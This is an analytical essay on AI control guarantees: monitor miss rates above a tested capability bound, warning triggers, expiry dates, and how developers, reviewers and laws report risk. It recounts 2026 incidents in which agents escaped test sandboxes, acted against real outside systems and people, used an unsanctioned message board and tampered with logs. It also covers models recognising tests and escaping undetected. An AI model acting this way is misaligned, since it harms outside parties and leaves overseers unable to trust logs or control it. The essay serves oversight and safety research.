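The change in the first row is especially large. A developer who had doubled the earlier maximum of 6 minutes for safety would have planned for 12-minute problems, but GPT-6 Astra's result was more than three times that. The minutes are only estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem differs from planning sabotage, but written reasoning is now a weaker basis for monitoring.

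The sandbox figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and escaped undetected in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all its runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for a control guarantee, which assumes that the model tries to escape. Neither escape rate applies to the released product, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning.

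The trend is also uneven. The unnamed model was the newest that AISI tested, but its result of 32% was well below that of Mythos 5.2. A bound based on release date would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

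AISI's results also complicate the use of strong models as test adversaries. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't prove the model acted differently, but if it did, its results may not show what it would do in real use.

### Past the last point tested

Suppose testers manage to build adversaries one and two generations ahead of the current model and use them against setup A. They measure miss rates of 1.1% and 4.7%, an increase of 3.6 percentage points in one generation. A straight line through these points predicts a miss rate of 8.4% at capability 3, but the true curve gives 18%.

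Perhaps they notice that the rate more than quadrupled and assume it will do so again. That assumption works better at capability 3 but fails at 4.

| Capability | True miss rate | Straight line | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 18% | 8.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 88% |

All three columns fit the measurements perfectly. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 10%, the straight line is the dangerous one, because it puts the failure capability at 3.44 when the true value is 2.54. A developer who relied on it would believe the safeguards could withstand 1.44 generations beyond the last test, when they could withstand only 0.54.

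An S-shaped curve fitted to the two points would predict every row correctly, but only because the example was built from such a curve. A real monitor's performance might drop sharply at a capability of 2.2, where the agent no longer needs to write down its plans, and two tests at lower capabilities could not reveal that drop.

Real measurements also contain sampling error. If 9 of 200 attempts at capability 2 get through, the observed rate is 4.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. Extending the curve increases the uncertainty, because an error in the slope has a larger effect with each further generation.

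As long as adversaries use their best strategies, the miss rate can't fall as capability rises. The 4.7% measured at capability 2 is therefore an upper limit for every weaker adversary, including those between the tested levels, and a lower limit for every stronger one. For stronger adversaries, the tests give no upper limit below 100%, unless another safeguard, such as RobotCorp's cap on force, works regardless of the adversary's skill.

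This gives the developer a reason to test at higher capabilities even when the result will be bad. If a test at capability 3 shows a miss rate of 18%, the developer learns that the miss rate passes the 10% limit between 2 and 3. A test at 2.5, which would show 9.5%, narrows the range to between 2.5 and 3. Without these tests, the developer knows only that the miss rate is within the limit at 2.

Flood planners face the same problem, since their records are short and the floods they worry about are rare. Almost all the countries in the European stress tests designed their nuclear plants for a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. According to NS Energy, France lacked confidence in most calculations for floods rarer than 1 in 1,000, so it extended its statistics only that far and then added a margin or a standard combination of events. The peer reviewers recommended comparing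 France's method with those of other countries.

A developer could report its results in a similar way:

> In tests on December 1, setup A missed 4.7% of attempts by adversaries of capability 2. We have not tested it above that level. A fitted curve suggests a miss rate of 18% at capability 3, but this assumes that no safeguard fails abruptly between 2 and 3.

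## Noticing that the bound has been passed

Suppose a developer tests setup A against adversaries of capability 2 and later uses it to monitor a model of capability 4. If that model is misaligned and makes 100 harmful attempts, the monitors catch about 50, compared with about 95 for a model of capability 2. Staff who count alarms would see the number fall by nearly half and could easily conclude that the newer model behaves better.

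A bound on covert capability is hard to check once the model is in use, because if the bound is wrong, the model is better at hiding than the developer believes and may also be able to hide the evidence of the error.

Logs without alarms are still some evidence against a misaligned model, but mostly against a weaker one. If a misaligned model makes one attempt a month, the chance of a month without an alarm is 4.7% at capability 2, so even one such month makes a misaligned model of that capability unlikely. At capability 6, the monitors miss 95% of attempts, and the chance of a year without an alarm is 56%. A year without alarms therefore cuts the odds that the developer is running such a model by less than half.

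### Signs and what they depend on

A warning sign, like a passed test, is usually informative when it appears. Its absence is reassuring only under further assumptions.

| Sign | What its absence is worth depends on |
|---|---|
| Alarms from monitors | Whether the monitors would notice an attempt |
| Suspicious written reasoning | Whether the model has to write its plans down |
| Bad behavior in the alignment assessment | Whether the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere |
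| A jump in visible test scores | Whether the model is trying and the test is hard enough |
| Surprising successes in ordinary work | Whether staff notice and report them |
| Near misses that outsiders notice | Whether the agent's actions affect anyone outside, and whether they look |
| Findings of outside auditors | Whether the company gives them the evidence |

Monitors, written reasoning and the alignment assessment depend directly on the bound. Test scores and successes at work depend on it less. A model that hid all its skill would be of little use, so the developer would presumably retrain or replace it.

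Visible skill is only an indirect sign of covert capability. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in early 2026 could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but did significantly worse at challenges that required stealth or an understanding of adversaries. A jump in programming ability is a good reason to retest covert capability, but it doesn't show how much it has risen.

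Outsiders who notice something odd on their own systems are useful because they keep their own records, which the agent may not be able to change. Auditors bring new questions and have less reason to be optimistic, but those who work from the developer's logs are not fully independent, because they can't find what the logs don't contain.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems or people during cybersecurity tests. The incidents took anywhere from days to months to come to light.

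| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly July 7 to 13 | Disclosed July 21 | 8 to 14 days until disclosure |
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | Found July 24 | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Found in August | About 7 months |
| UK AISI | July 25 to 28 | Found July 28 | Up to 3 days |

OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They got out through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A capability bound failed here, because the environment could contain the models only as long as they were unable to find a way out.

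*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the main week. It also reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and a log that an agent can alter is weak evidence about that agent.

OpenAI let the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), work on its premises for a total of six days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed.

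OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The failure was in the misconfigured connection described earlier, not in the capability bound, and the models needed only basic skills to get into the outside systems. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing.

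The earliest of these incidents went unnoticed for about three months, even though the models had not tried to conceal what they did. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts after the fact. A developer that takes this long to notice open misbehavior should expect to take longer if a model is hiding it.

The fourth incident surfaced when staff were gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

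The wider search is reassuring, though less than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but if we treat those as independent trials, it could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, by the formula for runs of failures. Claude may also overlook some of the same things in a transcript as the Claude model that produced it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that the systems they reached were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward the view that the systems were simulated, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying of the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behavior, but Anthropic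 built them after learning of the incidents, so they may do less well on the next one.

Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cybersecurity evaluations while it strengthened isolation and added live monitors that end a run and alert a person. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must now check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. Pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so Anthropic added tests for it.

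UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 is hard to generalize because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online.

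AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it did not revisit that judgment soon enough as models improved. In effect, the testers were relying on an unstated bound on what the models could do, with no expiry date. They had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need explicit instructions to leave real people alone, which is an assumption about what a model would try.

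AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. An outside software maintainer had refused malicious code that one agent submitted, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and testers must justify internet access each time rather than having it by default.

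Neither Anthropic nor AISI first learned of its incidents from a monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

### An early-warning threshold

People should notice more easily that a model has passed a bound when they can see the ability in use, as with speeding up research. Even so, Anthropic and METR interpreted the evidence differently in 2026.

Anthropic's threshold requires the doubled rate of progress described earlier, and the automation of research must plausibly explain the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold at the time.

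Anthropic's public view in August was that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

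The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. In METR's later analysis of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

With an interval this wide, the developer has to decide in advance which part of it will trigger a response. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, a developer that responds when the upper end reaches 2 will act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits for the lower end to reach 2 will act at about 2.5. Both could describe their threshold as "a factor of 2". For an early warning, the upper end makes more sense, because the purpose is to act before the evidence is conclusive.

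Outsiders who see only released models may also get the warning late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had asked Anthropic for more leading indicators and pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

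### What to fix in advance

An expiry date can help when a model passes the bound without giving any sign that would set off a trigger. The guarantee lapses on a stated day unless new tests support it, even if nothing unusual has appeared in the logs. DeepMind's scheming case had no such date, and neither did AISI's judgment about internet access.

The interval between tests determines part of how long a developer may go on relying on a false bound. Suppose testing takes one month and strengthening the safeguards takes two more, as in the earlier example. If a model is equally likely to pass the bound at any time between two rounds of tests that start *T* months apart, the average time until the safeguards catch up is

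*T*/2 + 1 + 2 months.

This comes to 6 months for tests every six months and 4.5 months for tests every three. If the developer instead narrows the agent's permissions as soon as the test results arrive, the last 2 months drop out of the formula. Testing every six months then leaves an average exposure of 4 months, which is less than testing twice as often without that fallback. (All of this assumes that the tests detect the problem. If they don't, the exposure continues until something else does.)

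Between tests, the developer needs triggers, each with a response that it has agreed beforehand. These might be:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| A new model, tool or permission | Retest before the agent gets it |
| A visible test score well above the forecast | Bring forward the tests of covert capability |
| A success that earlier tests suggested was impossible | Recheck the elicitation behind those tests |
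| An action outside the permitted scope, even a harmless one | Narrow permissions the same day and search past logs |
| An outsider's report of something the monitors missed | Suspend the measured miss rate and use the fallback |

An outsider's report of a missed attempt is the most serious of these signs, but its weight depends on how many attempts the monitors caught. If they caught 19 and an outsider found one more, that matches a miss rate of 5%. If they caught none, the one attempt the outsider found would have had only a 5% chance of being missed at that rate.

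Triggers also go off by mistake. If each of the five has a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, and they are independent, at least one will go off falsely in 23% of quarters and 64% of years. The first response therefore has to be easy enough to carry out that staff aren't tempted to explain the trigger away. Anthropic found something similar in its training, where human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

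It helps to decide in advance who may dismiss a trigger, and to require a written reason for dismissing it. Thresholds may also need to change. Anthropic, for instance, updated its threshold for automated research between its last two risk reports. A developer that changes a threshold can apply both the old and new versions until the next round of tests, so that the change doesn't accidentally cancel a warning.

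The fallback has to work even if the bound is false. The developer could narrow the agent's permissions, provided the agent can't regain the old ones whatever it tries, or return to an older model whose limits the developer knows better. Asking the same monitors to watch more closely doesn't meet the requirement. The developer should also practice the fallback, since a team that has never worked without the agent may be unable to. If permissions narrow automatically on the expiry date, nobody has to make an unpopular decision to interrupt useful work.

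### Assessing each release or the whole company

Developers have usually assessed the risk from a model when they release it, which lets them delay the release if the result is bad. But by then the model may have been in use inside the company for months, and some models are never released. The model that contributed most to the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule requiring assessment before release would not have covered it.

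In a pilot with four developers covering February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed each company's internal use of agents as a whole. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

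It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, which is a reason to repeat the exercise on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a release. Assessing the whole company also makes it easier to notice weaker monitoring or broader permissions, which can use up the margin even when the model stays the same.

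The pilot depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so a company's absence would not have been a warning sign. Companies could also redact information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

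A fixed schedule can also be too slow on its own. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If that came eight months after the first, a model gaining 2 points a month would have gained 16, more than the 12-point margin in the earlier example. The two approaches work better together, with periodic reviews of the company and a shorter test before it starts using each new model internally, whether or not it plans to release the model.

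## Reporting the bound and what follows if it is wrong

People outside the company who have to rely on a control guarantee, such as customers or regulators, usually have only what the developer has published. If that is only a rating of "low", they can't work out what would happen if the model were better at hiding than the developer thinks. To do so, they need the bound and the results for abilities above it.

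### A statement for setup A

Suppose setup A consists of three monitors, any one of which can raise an alarm. A developer might publish the following. Capability is measured in model generations above the best estimate for the current model.

> Setup A must miss no more than 10% of harmful attempts by model X with tools T and permissions P. We assume the model's covert capability is at most 1, the 95% upper limit from tests that included fine-tuning. This limit does not account for sandbagging that fine-tuning failed to remove.

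| Adversary's capability | Attempts missed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2,000 test attempts |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2,000 test attempts |
| 3 | 18% | Fitted curve, untested |
| 4 | 50% | Fitted curve, untested |

> We have tested a margin of 1 generation. The fitted curve reaches 10% at capability 2.54, but the requirement could fail anywhere above 2. At capability 2, the requirement holds with any one monitor off (at most 8% of attempts missed) but not with two off (20%). The monitors share weaknesses. If their errors were independent, only 0.8% of attempts would get past all three. This statement expires on March 1, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or monitors change. When it expires, the access system stops agents from changing production code, and no agent can override this block.

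A reader who doubts the bound can put in other probabilities. Suppose a skeptic gives an 80% chance that the model's capability is 1, a 15% chance that it is 2 and a 5% chance that it is 4. The expected miss rate is

0.80 × 1.1% + 0.15 × 4.7% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 4.1%,

and more than half of this comes from the 5% chance of the strongest model. If the developer had published only the first row, the skeptic would have had to allow for every attempt above the bound succeeding, which gives 21%. So a developer can gain from publishing results above the bound, even bad ones.

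| Question | "The risk is low" | Statement for setup A |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is serious harm? | Unlikely, in the developer's judgment | No answer |
| What is the bound? | No answer | Capability 1 |
| How far beyond it do the monitors meet the requirement? | No answer | 1 generation by test, 1.54 by the curve |
| What happens further out? | No answer | 18% missed at 3 and 50% at 4, if the curve holds |
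| How many monitors may fail? | No answer | One |
| When does the claim lapse? | No answer | March 1, or on any change |
| What happens then? | No answer | Agents can't change production code |

The first row is a reason to publish both. To estimate risk from a miss rate, a reader also needs to know how likely the model is to be misaligned, how often it would attempt something harmful, and how much harm one missed attempt could do. The rating includes the developer's judgment of all three.

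But people use the words in risk ratings loosely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarizes Anthropic as arguing that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR then wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low". Ten months later, news outlets reported Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) even put the new rating in a category of "smaller hazards", although that part of Anthropic's report concerns catastrophic harm.

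### What the developers publish

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might impose later, and released it with an internal review and METR's review. The report gives its conclusion as a rating and has several of the parts that a reader needs, including a period of validity and conditions for covering later models.

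In the August 2026 report, Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. They are the right things to worry about, but listing them doesn't show how much each one matters. Some measurement would help for each.

| Limitation | What would show how much it matters |
|---|---|
| Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes | Miss rates above the bound, and the failure capability |
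| Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale | The distance from the bound to the nearest known cliff edge |
| Models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes | How differently a model behaves when it recognizes a test |
| Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects | The share of deliberately planted cases that auditors find |

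Anthropic has since published a figure that bears on the third limitation, in the system card it released with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts scored 6 or higher on a ten-point scale of test awareness, up from 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the model's internal activity suggests that treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. But cheema found little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

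The missing estimate could matter a little or a lot. Suppose auditors see misbehavior in 1% of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly in the 43% where it recognizes the test. The rate in the other 57% is then about 1.8%, a modest correction. Now suppose the model would misbehave only when the stakes are high, and it recognizes every high-stakes test. However many transcripts the auditors read, they would find no misbehavior.

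Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence for the first claim, because a model with strong covert capabilities could approve the assessment too.

According to METR's *Updates*, OpenAI let a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, stress-test its internal monitoring for three weeks, and they found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise covered the system as it stood on and before July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders therefore need a new test, with a stated miss rate, to know how well the repaired system works.

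*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides evidence about the bound itself. It describes tests of the two abilities on which the company's scheming safety case rests. Finding the capability level at which Google's monitors fail would require separate tests, with adversaries that do have stealth and situational awareness.

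### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage while finding weaknesses in the arguments for them.

METR (2025) disagreed with the pilot report mainly about reasoning that leaves no trace. METR thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still considered such reasoning unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited capabilities. The second reason is itself a capability bound, and the results on mathematics without written working suggest it has weakened since then. METR also recommended changes to incident tracking, more tests and the filtering of training data.

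METR's main concern about the Opus 4.6 report was the alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested to METR that similar behavior might remain undetected. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

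METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer can't use that kind of evidence when it first deploys a model, or for a model it never releases. Even after release, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it had already happened and was still undiscovered when METR wrote its review in March.

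A reader should also judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did with Anthropic's February argument about automated research. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended reading the original. Publishing both is good practice because a reader who saw only the revised argument might never learn what was wrong with the first.

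The October review of the August misalignment section was lighter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed minor points such as wording but none of their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work.

A company's veto over outside reviews can mislead readers even if the company never edits the reviews it allows. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews are critical and companies block half of those. Readers then see 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18%, are critical. Medical researchers face a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many journals address it by requiring researchers to register a trial before it starts. A developer could announce each outside review when commissioning it, so that readers would notice if one were missing.

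### What to keep secret

The hardest conflict so far between secrecy and checking was over METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove, it said, "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

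Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves weight, because if the evidence that AI research is accelerating also helps rivals accelerate, publishing it increases the risk that METR was assessing. Sharing secrets with reviewers also gives attackers another target. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that couldn't redact anything might also not let reviewers in at all. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the assessment.

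However, METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. More readers would help most with this kind of evidence, because a second expert might see an explanation that the first missed. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

The company also decides what to withhold, and it has an interest in how the result looks. In August, for instance, Anthropic omitted from its public report some of its doubt about whether the speed-up was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An exact estimate might help competitors, but admitting that the estimate could be on either side of the threshold would hardly have helped them.

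Reviewers aren't fully independent either. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

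Developers have less reason to keep a control guarantee secret than to keep research data secret. Nothing in the statement for setup A would help a rival train a better model. The developer can publish how many attempts got past the monitors, but it should keep descriptions of those attempts private because they could help an attacker or a later model that had read them.

The same goes for the scope of a search. After Anthropic reported its first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked which period, models and types of test the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. The office did not consider its questions fully answered. The discovery of the fourth incident showed that they were good questions, and the answers would probably have been of little use to a competitor.

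Several arrangements fall between full publication and full secrecy:

- The developer can show everything to reviewers. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave the redacted text to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. This works if the reviewers are competent and free to report bad news.
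- Reviewers can describe what is missing. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, the contents page of an earlier risk report by Anthropic lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", so a reader can't even tell what it is about.
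- A government can demand the full text. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike a reviewer, Congress doesn't need the company's goodwill, but it would need experts to interpret what it got.
- The developer can publish later, once the information is less useful to rivals. This suits research data better than control evidence, because by then the model and its monitors may both have changed.

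Employees are another check because many of them can see the evidence. Anthropic let its technical staff read the redacted parts of the pilot report. Some staff are more worried than their employers' ratings would suggest. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reports that at least 24 people at the two companies told Axios that researchers can't control the most advanced models. One researcher expected models smarter than people to deceive them successfully. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it concerns the range above the bound, where a rating gives outsiders nothing to compare it with.

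### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer than US state law to requiring such a statement. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, give details of the safety margin, and describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

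A developer would naturally report a failure capability among the foreseeable conditions. However, the Code doesn't require a number, so a developer could write that the justification would fail if the model became "substantially more capable". The public may also see little of this, because developers have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

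California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

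California doesn't specifically require developers to state the bound behind an assessment or what would happen if a model exceeded it. Its redaction rules are more useful. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. A heading such as "Appendix redacted" would therefore be hard to defend unless the topic itself were sensitive.

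The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong. Even so, a cautious lawyer might prefer a rating such as "low" to a table of miss rates, because an investigator with the test records can check whether a miss rate of 4.7% was accurate but would have trouble proving that "low" was false.
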